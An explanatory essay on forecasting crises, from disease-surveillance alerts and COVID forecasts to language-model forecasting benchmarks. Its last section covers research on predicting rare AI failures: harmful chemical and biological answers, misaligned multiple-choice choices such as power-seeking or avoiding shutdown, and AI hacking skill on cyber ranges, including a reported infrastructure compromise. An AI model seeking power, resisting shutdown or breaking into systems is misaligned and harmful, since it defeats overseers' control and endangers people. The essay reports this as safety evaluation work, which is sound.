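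In the spring of 2009, a new H1N1 flu virus started a pandemic, and Google Flu Trends badly underestimated its first wave in the United States. With so many candidate search terms and only a few years of data, some terms matched flu only because they were also popular in winter. The engineers had noticed this and removed terms about high school basketball, but less obvious ones remained. In 2014 the political scientist David Lazer and three colleagues called the original version "part flu detector, part winter detector". Testing on held-out data could not reveal the problem, because flu had come in winter in those years too.

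Google revised the model in September 2009, but Lazer and colleagues found that it later overestimated flu instead of underestimating it, doing so in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013, its estimate was more than double the official figure. These errors may have arisen partly because people also search for flu when it is in the news, and because Google kept changing how its search engine suggested terms. Official figures that were three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu than the model did. Google closed the public website in 2015 and, according to the Associated Press, passed its technology to groups such as HealthMap to build their own models.

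### The alerts of 30 and 31 December 2019

HealthMap, run from Boston Children's Hospital, was one of the systems that picked up COVID-19 within hours of the first public reports. Its software scans news, social media and official reports in many languages for mentions of disease. ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, relies on a worldwide network of volunteers and a small staff of health professionals. BlueDot, a Toronto company, uses software to sort news and other reports for its experts, and combines these reports with airline data.

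The Associated Press reconstructed the timing of the first two alerts, and the Hoover Institution (2021) describes what set off all three:

| | Alert (Boston time) | What prompted it | Assessment of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthMap | 30 December, 11:12 p.m. | Chinese-language local news and social media | 3 out of 5 |
| ProMED | About 30 minutes later | An email about a social media post discussing a Wuhan health agency's notice | No score, but a more detailed report and a request for information |
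| BlueDot | 31 December | Foreign-language press and other reports | No published score |

HealthMap's software sent its alert half an hour before ProMED's volunteers sent theirs, but that lead is misleading. Marjorie Pollack, a ProMED editor in New York, had started work on an alert about four hours before HealthMap sent its own. She spent the time looking for confirmation and found it in a report by a Chinese financial journalist. HealthMap's researchers took days to recognize how important their alert was. The Next Web's *AI sent first coronavirus alert, but underestimated the danger* (2020) notes that both alerts came before BlueDot's, which early press reports had credited as the first.

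All three alerts followed local reports. HealthMap sent its alert at 12:12 p.m. on 31 December, Wuhan time. By then, doctors in the city had been treating unexplained pneumonia for days, the health agency had written its notice, and the doctor Li Wenliang had warned former classmates in an online group. The earliest known patients had fallen ill weeks before. The systems therefore helped news spread faster about an outbreak that people in Wuhan had already found, and they could have done little if nobody there had written about it.

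Estimates of the warning systems' lead over WHO also depend on which dates are compared. The Hoover Institution puts the lead at ten days, *From fragmented to integrated surveillance in LMICs* gives nine for BlueDot, and University of Toronto Magazine's *A Sentinel for Global Health* gives about a week. These figures measure the time until WHO issued a public warning. WHO's office in China learned of the cluster on 31 December, so the systems detected it at most a day before WHO did.

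### How often the alerts are right

Before the pandemic, BlueDot had tested its software on past data. According to the University of Toronto Magazine, WHO reported 37 outbreaks between July 2017 and June 2018. Online media covered 33 of them, and the software flagged 31, on average 43 days before WHO's announcement. This 84% catch rate across varied outbreaks is good evidence that news reports often appear before official ones. But the article doesn't include the number of false alarms, and BlueDot's founder, Kamran Khan, says outbreaks appear every day and the vast majority stay small.

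An alert can also come well before an official announcement and still be late. In Wuhan, one alert came a week before WHO's public warning but about a month after the first illnesses. Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues (2026) built a reference dataset for this reason in *Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System*. They argue that a lack of data on when outbreaks began has held back evaluations of systems that use news and other informal reports. They explain that the start of an outbreak is commonly defined as the earliest symptoms or death that investigators can link to it. Investigators often identify that case long afterwards, if at all.

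The most concrete figures on workload come from *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Germany's public health institute used Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system developed by WHO and the European Commission. Over two weeks in July 2023, the institute's team reported 20 threats. A feed of 56 chosen sources contained 15 of them on the day of screening, while a feed of more than 1,000 sources contained 16.

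The larger feed caught one more threat and was typically half a day faster, but it contained 35,546 articles instead of 1,138. The team had to read about 76 articles per threat with the small feed and would have had to read more than 2,200 with the large one. These catch rates are probably too high, because Martín-Sánchez and colleagues could count only threats that the team had found somewhere. They also found that 21 of the 56 chosen sources had stopped supplying articles. EIOS still listed 16 of those as active, so the team could have mistaken a broken source for a region with no threats to report.

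Zhang (2026), in *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, pooled published results and estimated that 36% of alerts are correct (95% confidence interval 14% to 66%). This deserves little weight as a general figure because the share was 5.6% for a system looking for Ebola cases in Sierra Leone and 95.3% for one covering many diseases in Yemen. Zhang also reviewed the studies without a second reviewer, and one table entry cites "Conversation History", apparently left over from a chatbot.

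*Predicting pandemics, predicting people* reports that a newer system combining several data sources did better. The system caught 83.3% of outbreaks, with a median lead of 9.3 days over official confirmation, and 76.9% of its alerts were correct. Those percentages could come from a test with as few as 12 outbreaks and 13 alerts, and the article warns against applying them to other diseases or places.

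### More languages, more alerts

Text-scanning systems are limited by the languages they cover. EPIWATCH, an Australian system, added Nigerian Pidgin and then recorded 112 outbreak reports for Nigeria in March 2024. *Early Detection and Surveillance of Infectious Disease Outbreaks in Nigeria* compares this with a median of 27 for March in earlier years. The new language probably helped, but the comparison cannot separate better detection from more disease, and Nigeria had a serious diphtheria epidemic at the time. The baseline is also inconsistent, because its median for Lassa fever alone is 29 reports, more than the 27 for all diseases together.

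A warning system can collect more reports without giving more warning. EPIWATCH's archive for October to December 2019 contains 113 reports of unexplained respiratory illness, many times the usual number. Of these, 72 came from Russia, and the developers had added Russian to the system that September. Only six came from China, though someone looking back could take the increase for an early sign of COVID-19. No analysts were reviewing the data at the time. Doctors face the same difficulty, and *Analysing outbreak signals, 2013–2024* describes how feeds full of duplicates and small local events can overwhelm them. At a hospital in Amsterdam, senior physicians now pick out the relevant reports each week.

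In two of the best-known outbreaks of 2024, the first signs came from people close to the patients or animals. In one, veterinarians in Texas noticed dairy cows giving less milk, and laboratory tests in March identified H5N1 bird flu. Genetic analysis later suggested that the virus had entered cattle in late 2023 and spread for months before it was identified. Scientists had watched H5N1 for decades and already considered it one of the most dangerous viruses, but they were surprised to find it in cattle.

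By early December 2024, health workers in the Panzi district of the Democratic Republic of Congo had reported 406 cases of an unexplained illness. News media around the world speculated about "Disease X", a placeholder name for an unknown pandemic threat. Tests pointed to malaria and common respiratory infections, made worse by malnutrition.

### Flagging a disease nobody has seen

The Panzi alarm illustrates the strength and the weakness of anomaly detection, which flags anything unusual. Suppose a hospital sees an average of four unexplained pneumonias a week, with random variation that follows a Poisson distribution. Ten or more would occur by chance in about 0.8% of weeks, so a system could raise an alarm at ten without being trained on any examples of the new disease. But a country with 1,000 such hospitals would get about eight false alarms a week.

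AIDS was discovered through an anomaly in drug requests. In 1981 an employee of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) noticed unusual requests for a drug to treat a rare pneumonia in young men with no known reason to have it. HIV had by then been spreading unnoticed among people for decades, because it causes no distinctive illness for years after infection. A disease that looks ordinary, or one that arrives during flu season, can go unnoticed for the same reason.

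An anomaly also gives very little information about how far a disease will spread. The hospital's first-week count of ten pneumonia patients fits several very different outbreaks. The patients may all have breathed the same contaminated air, in which case the outbreak may already be over. If the disease passes between people and each case causes 0.5 others on average, the ten cases will lead to about ten more. If each causes 2.5 others, the fifth round of infections alone will contain nearly 1,000 people.

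Telling these possibilities apart requires tracing who infected whom, or watching case counts over several rounds of infection. On 20 January 2020, three weeks after the first alerts, Chinese officials publicly confirmed that COVID-19 was passing between people. HealthMap's score of 3 was too low in hindsight, but a short report of unexplained pneumonia could not have justified a confident 5.

### Forecasting an epidemic's turning points

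Once a disease has spread, forecasters can use its recent growth and what they know about how people travel. In early January 2020, Khan and the physician Isaac Bogoch used flight data to see where travellers from Wuhan went. The Associated Press reports that Thailand, Japan and Hong Kong received the most, and that cases appeared there within days. Because the new virus spread by a known mechanism, air travel, they could make a good forecast without data from past outbreaks of the disease.

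Predicting the number of cases proved much harder. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research teams in a common format, before the outcomes were known, and combined them into an ensemble. Velma Lopez of the CDC and colleagues scored about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made by 24 teams between August 2020 and December 2021. Most models beat a baseline that assumed no change, and the ensembles did best.

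The forecasts did worst when cases were rising or falling quickly. Their 95% prediction intervals should have contained the outcome 95% of the time, but they contained it less than half the time during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals most needed forecasts.

Turning points are hard to forecast because the same case history can lead to very different outcomes. If an area has 1,000 cases a week and growth of 30% a week, extending the trend gives 2,856 cases four weeks later. If people start avoiding each other and cases instead fall by 20% a week, there will be 410, about a seventh of the forecast. The change does not show up in the data at once, because reported cases reflect infections from a week or more earlier. A new variant can cause an equally large error in the other direction.

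Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because people who die have usually been infected for several weeks, so case counts already indicated some of the coming deaths. Case forecasts had no such early indicator, and they also depended on how people and governments would respond, which is the problem Lucas described in economics. Bogoch told the Associated Press that forecasting became harder once governments took strong measures. China's quarantine of whole cities had no close precedent for a model to learn from.

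### Between the warning and the response

A late response can follow from late detection, from a failure to understand the alert, or from a decision not to act on it. The West African Ebola epidemic began in December 2013, but laboratories did not identify the virus until March 2014, which was a failure of detection. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating patients there, called the epidemic unprecedented at the end of March, yet WHO did not declare an international emergency until August. Better software for scanning the news might have shortened the delay in detection, but it would not have shortened the delay between the charity's warning and WHO's declaration.

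People outside China had a public alert about COVID-19 by the end of December, and evidence that it spread between people by 20 January. Some groups used the time well, including researchers in Berlin who had developed a test by mid-January. But about five million people had left Wuhan before the city stopped outbound travel in late January, and most European governments did not close schools or ban large gatherings until March, even though they had already been warned.

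The German evaluation found a similar gap in everyday work. The institute's team reported 223 threats in six months, and 27 of them reached the weekly national conference of health authorities. Only two of the team's six officers agreed that the threats they found through EIOS led to public health action, although the officers disagreed about whether passing on information counts as action. Evaluations usually don't track what happens after an alert, so there is little evidence on how often these systems change what people do.

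It is sometimes reasonable not to act on a warning, because few outbreaks become pandemics and governments would not close their borders for every one. The Associated Press fairly compared these systems to car alarms, "easily triggered and sometimes ignored". There have been about five pandemics of flu or coronaviruses since 1918. If WHO reports 37 outbreaks a year, as in BlueDot's test period, about one in 800 becomes such a pandemic.

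But the cost rule for conflict prevention gives different thresholds for different responses. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, and either of two measures would reduce that cost by 1%, or $100 billion. Developing a test for $10 million is then worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic is above 0.01%, while a travel ban that costs $10 billion requires a chance above 10%. An alert about an unexplained pneumonia is enough to justify developing the test, but the travel ban requires evidence that the disease spreads between people, and by then the ban may be less effective.

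## Language models forecasting events after their training data ends

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give a probability for any event that someone can describe in words, including one that has never happened, whereas a banking model can estimate only the risk of a banking crisis. Researchers have been scoring language models' forecasts against human ones since 2023. There is now a fair amount of evidence about the models' accuracy, but almost all of it concerns ordinary events.

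### From question to probability

Developers usually build software for doing research, called a scaffold, around the model. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) describes a leading scaffold from the company Cassi AI, which splits the question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and filters out anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

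The forecasting platform Metaculus runs simpler bots to compare models. Each bot receives the question, the rules for settling it and a summary of the news. Before giving a probability, it must write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt also includes the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome".

Many systems combine several forecasts by taking the median. If five runs give 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 60%, the median is 7%. This protects against a run that misread the question, but if the fifth run was the only one to detect a new danger, the median discards its warning.

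Language models don't need a list of past crises to make forecasts. The bank logit learned from ten indicators and 22 crises, whereas a language model's training text includes theories of bank runs, histories of panics that predate every dataset, and scenarios for disasters that had not happened. In October 2019, for example, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran a public exercise about a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus. A model trained on text from that month could have drawn on it, although no dataset of past outbreaks contained COVID-19. But people have also written about many disasters that never happened, so the model still has to estimate which scenarios are likely.

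### Why tests on past events mislead

The quickest way to test a forecasting system is to ask it about events that happened after its training data ended. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show how the answers can still leak, often in ways harder to prevent than the leakage in the civil-war papers.

The model may already have read the outcome, because the cutoff dates that developers publish are only a guide. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. (It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a visit in October.)

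Search engines also leak information about later events, even when researchers restrict them to old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. The pages may have been old, but newer software ranked them. Those results would give a large hint to a system being tested on whether it could have foreseen COVID-19.

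The choice of questions can also give away the answer. One dataset contained only questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Nobody could have confirmed a "no" before 2036, so the question's presence in the dataset means that the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues found this kind of problem in at least 3.8% of that dataset and at least 10% of another. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different flaw, which is that they become too specific. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

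Even a little leakage matters when scores are close. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had a Brier score of 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the median of expert forecasters. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. Their live test on 64 prediction markets was too small to show whether the system or the markets did better.

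*Hindcast* (2026) avoids search leaks by replaying old prediction markets with an archive of Reddit posts frozen at the date of each forecast. Reading the posts improved forecasts only when people had already discussed whatever decided the outcome, and made them worse when the posts contained only speculation. This is discouraging for unprecedented crises, since speculation may be all that anyone has written about them. Live systems can also retrieve fabricated evidence through open web searches, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out.

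### Models trained only on old text

A cleaner approach is to train a model only on text written up to a chosen date. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, which was trained on books from 1880 to 1914. Its outputs contain no later ideas, but it is far smaller than modern models and writes less coherently.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures the probability that a similar model, TypewriterLM, assigns to short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. For TypewriterLM and other historical models, this probability begins to fall around the cutoff date and is lower for later events. This is good evidence that the models have little knowledge of events after the cutoff, but it doesn't test foresight, because the details of a particular war would seem improbable in advance even to someone who rightly expected a war.

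In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), models with different cutoffs completed sentences about six events between 2001 and 2022, including the Enron scandal, SARS and the 2008 financial crisis. No model named an event from after its cutoff. For the 2020 pandemic, several named an earlier one instead, writing "Spanish flu" or "Asian flu". The cutoff may not explain these answers, since one version whose training period included 2020 also wrote "Spanish flu".

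No one seems to have published a test of whether a date-limited model would have given a high probability to a later war or crash. To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, such a test would have to include many feared wars and crashes that never happened. It would also need a better model than these date-limited ones, and the strongest models all have recent training data.

### Live results in 2025 and 2026

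The safest test is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes. Early results were poor. *Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts that in a live 2023 tournament, GPT-4's forecasts were not significantly better than answering 50% to every question.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. A later FRI update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close around November 2026. The gap closed sooner, and by July 2026 Cassi's system and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable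 from the superforecasters.

The superforecasters in that comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, so FRI has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares constantly improving systems with a two-year-old measurement of human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and FRI planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

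Metaculus avoids this problem by giving the same new questions to bots and to ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and hiding the Pros' forecasts from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability was about 18% lower than the Pros'. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

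| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bot team combines the ten best bots. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

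Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which they compete alongside people. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports the first win by an AI. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that bots held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. A single win is weaker evidence than the team comparison. Paleka and colleagues explain that when many questions depend on the same event, such as an election, an overconfident forecaster who guesses that event correctly can finish ahead of a better one.

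### Forecasting without a market price

About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, where the current price or crowd forecast already serves as a probability. FRI considers these questions the better test of judgement because they often concern novel, one-off events. But participants see the price from ten days before the deadline, so Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, asked how they compared with someone who simply submitted it. The scores below are on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better:

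| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was significantly better after Dominus corrected for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the price in uncorrected tests, and Dominus considers those tests fair because others had singled out both beforehand.

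The second row matters most for a crisis that has never happened, because there will often be no market on it. Without a market price, the baseline models were barely better than answering 50% every time. This result probably understates what the best systems could do, because the baseline models lacked the research tools that competitors use and the figure is a median over many test rounds. Still, the result suggests that a good part of the models' apparent skill comes from the people who set the price.

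The questions are also less novel than FRI's description suggests. Half of the market questions in Dominus's data had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so they were close to settled.

### Why the scores reveal little about rare events

If a crisis has a 5% chance of happening and a model forecasts 1%, the model's expected Brier score is worse than that of a forecaster who gives the true 5% by (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016. That is less than a tenth of the 0.017 gap between the best models and superforecasters, so a model could understate every such risk fivefold with little effect on its ranking. But a government that acts when the forecast risk passes 2% would do nothing at 1%, when the correct forecast would have led it to act.

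Paleka and colleagues give a starker example, a test in which half the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the other questions scores 0.125. Another has no skill on the rare events but lowers its score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an overall score of about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, although the first would be far more valuable as a warning system.

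Metaculus's logarithmic score penalizes such misses more heavily, but the result then depends on whether a rare event occurs. If the Pros forecast 5% and the bots 1%, the bots gain 4 points if the event doesn't occur and lose 161 if it does. The spring comparison had 99 questions, so one such event would have moved the average by about 1.6 points, more than the gap between the teams.

The questions rarely concern crises. Typical ones in the spring tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. In ForecastBench, about half of the 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulated do concern armed conflict, but they follow fixed templates, such as whether violence will increase in a given country. FRI says that language models are especially well suited to looking up data and establishing base rates for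 questions of this type. A model could score well on them and still fail to predict the first war in a peaceful country.

Few published results report low-probability questions separately, and almost none concern events without precedent. The most relevant is *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), also from FRI, which tests forecasts of quantities whose growth accelerates but may suddenly stop. It uses simulated epidemics and real data on COVID-19, measles, housing markets and hyperinflation. More capable models made worse forecasts. They raised their highest estimates by extrapolating the growth, but their lowest estimates did not change. Knowledge of the subject did not reliably improve the forecasts.

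The usual yes-or-no questions hid this problem. Suppose an epidemic is doubling every week but peaks early, and the number of cases turns out to be 3,000. Two models gave a 90% chance of more than 2,000 cases, so they get the same Brier score. But one put its 95th percentile at 10,000 cases and the other at 40,000. A standard score for that percentile penalizes each model by 5% of the overshoot, which is 350 for the first and 1,850 for the second. When FRI scored the same forecasts with a method that included the extremes, the more capable models went from scoring better to scoring worse.

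This error causes false alarms about the size of an outbreak rather than missed alarms. The models extrapolate the current trend, as the teams forecasting COVID-19 cases often did, and so fail to predict when it will end.

### How people did on AI milestones

Human experts also struggle with developments that have no close precedent. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity, along with shorter-term questions that could test their accuracy. Of its 172 questions, 38 have now resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities they gave to four AI results that came true:

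| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results followed from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so these count as fewer than four separate mistakes. The forecasters were not always too cautious about new technology, since they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 32 times too high.

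Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual members beat a rule that assumed no change. FRI attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not occur. The rule scores well on those questions because it always predicts no change, which also means it could never warn of a crisis. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on the risk of a catastrophe by 2100, so the short-term results don't show whose long-term warnings to trust.

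Shorter-term forecasts of AI progress have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predicted and actual benchmark scores for 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. But for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

AI forecasters also struggle to anticipate events unlike those in their training data. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, that year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. One surprise doesn't prove that the 5% estimate was wrong, but Alexander says forecasters underestimate AI progress every year.

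### Does broad knowledge make up for missing precedents?

Language models have the clearest advantage when the evidence for a new crisis is in text but not in any dataset. Silicon Valley Bank's losses were in the notes to its accounts, and newspapers reported Russian troops gathering near Ukraine. A model that reads these documents can connect them to what it has learned about bank runs or invasions, which a logit with ten indicators cannot do. The models also do not always predict that past patterns will repeat. In one example from Metaculus, the professional forecasters expected Chinese youth unemployment to fall after July, as it usually did, while the bots correctly forecast that it would stay high.

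The evidence that language models favour the familiar partly reflects how people build and score them. Prompts that stress the status quo, medians that discard outliers and benchmarks full of everyday questions all favour forecasts that no crisis will occur. These practices are sound for most questions, and developers could change them for a warning system. *Hindcast* found a weakness that would be harder to fix: reading helped only if someone had already identified what mattered. A language model may therefore be good at finding a warning that a few people have written down but much worse at producing a new one.

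Current evidence shows that language models have an advantage in reading, but nobody has shown that their probabilities are right for events without precedent. Warning systems also need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a bank run is if the regulator raises capital requirements. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions in FRI's tests about a year earlier.

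FRI is now trying to test such forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Real history happens only once, but researchers can replay a saved game hundreds of times, with or without one change, and count how often a disaster follows. They could then compare the model's forecast with a known true risk, even one as low as 1%. This would not test forecasts of a new mechanism, because a game contains only the kinds of disaster its rules allow.

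## Attempts to forecast failures of AI systems

Forecasters of AI failures have some advantages over forecasters of wars and financial crises, although their record is still short. Developers can run an AI model on the same input thousands of times, which nobody can do with a bank or a country. They can also put the model in situations that have never come up in real use and read a transcript of what it did.

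### Rare behaviour at large scale

A company might test a model on a thousand queries before release, and the model might then answer billions. If it gives dangerous instructions once in a million queries, the test will almost certainly miss it. By the rule of three, a thousand harmless answers show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean nearly 3,000 failures per million queries.

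*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from the same thousand queries. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query 999 times and give a harmful answer on the thousandth. The chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour is its elicitation probability, p. Researchers can estimate p by sampling many answers to the same query, or by calculating from the model's word probabilities how likely one particular harmful answer is. A query can therefore have a measurable p even if it has never produced a failure.

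Next, Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. Extreme value theory suggests that the tail will be roughly a straight line for many kinds of data. The forecast for the worst query among a much larger number n comes from extending this line, reading off ψ, and converting it back into a probability.

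If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by the same fraction. That makes a small example easy to work by hand, using two points instead of ten. Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, or 10⁻³, and the tenth worst has 0.01%, or 10⁻⁴. The tenth worst of 1,000 stands for the worst of 100, so going from 100 queries to 1,000 multiplied the exponent by 3/4. Repeating that step gives the forecasts:

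| Number of queries | Exponent | Worst elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |

An ordinary test that sampled each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have recorded no failures. Yet among 100,000 queries, the developer should expect one with about a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer. Someone who sent that query 100 times would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

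The forecast is sensitive to luck. If the worst test query had come out at 0.3% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 10%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it remains.

Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they tested the method on the company's Claude models. They generated 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases. Underestimates are the worse error in a safety test, and the method made them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

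However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Most of this error probably didn't matter in practice, because the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

The same data can be used to forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which may be high even when each query is unlikely to cause one. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 86%. Forecasts of this probability from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

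Jones and colleagues also tried the method on misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, of the kind that businesses write for their chatbots, and asked it multiple-choice questions. Forecasts matter most when no instructions in the small test made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option. In those cases, the method's forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 14 percentage points on average, only slightly better than the simpler method's 18. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools.

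This kind of extrapolation covers failures that are rarer than any seen in the test but come from the same process, as with the flood higher than any on record. Someone must also have thought of the behaviour beforehand and be able to recognize it. The method assumes that queries in use resemble those in the test, but Jones and colleagues note that attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model.

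A change of setting can easily matter more to a forecast than the extrapolation. CyberScoop reports that after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI found its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could be more than 100 times lower under ChatGPT's production settings than under test conditions. A developer who measured the rate under production settings and then gave the model more freedom would underestimate the risk.

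### Extrapolating hacking skill

Another approach is to measure how quickly models are improving at something dangerous and estimate when they will pass a threshold. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses it to track hacking skill. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability.

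If a horizon of h minutes doubles every d months, it reaches h × 2^(t/d) after t months. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. A threshold 16 times the current horizon is four doublings away, so reaching it would take 32 months at the first rate and about 19 at the second. Three months of new data therefore made the expected date about a year earlier.

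Even the faster estimate was too slow. Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, and eight months of growth from its 16 minutes gives 32 minutes at the November rate or 52 at the February rate. In AISI's spring 2026 results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the test's longest tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them. AISI estimates that each of these tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line, but no reasonable adjustment closes a gap that large. The tasks had also become too easy for the test to measure how far the models had moved beyond the trend.

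AISI had described its curve as "not a future prediction", so the curve was not a failed forecast. But anyone who had used it as a forecast would have been badly late, and the usual checks would not have warned them. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out, yet a trend that is stable across all the data behind it can still break with the next model.

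METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks time horizons on software tasks in general, and that trend held when Mythos Preview was included. AISI calculates from METR's data that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.2 months without the model and 4.0 months with it. The trend that broke was narrower and more closely related to the danger. The forecasts of 2025 scores on Cybench, another hacking test, had also been too low.

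### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that they have to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. That version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

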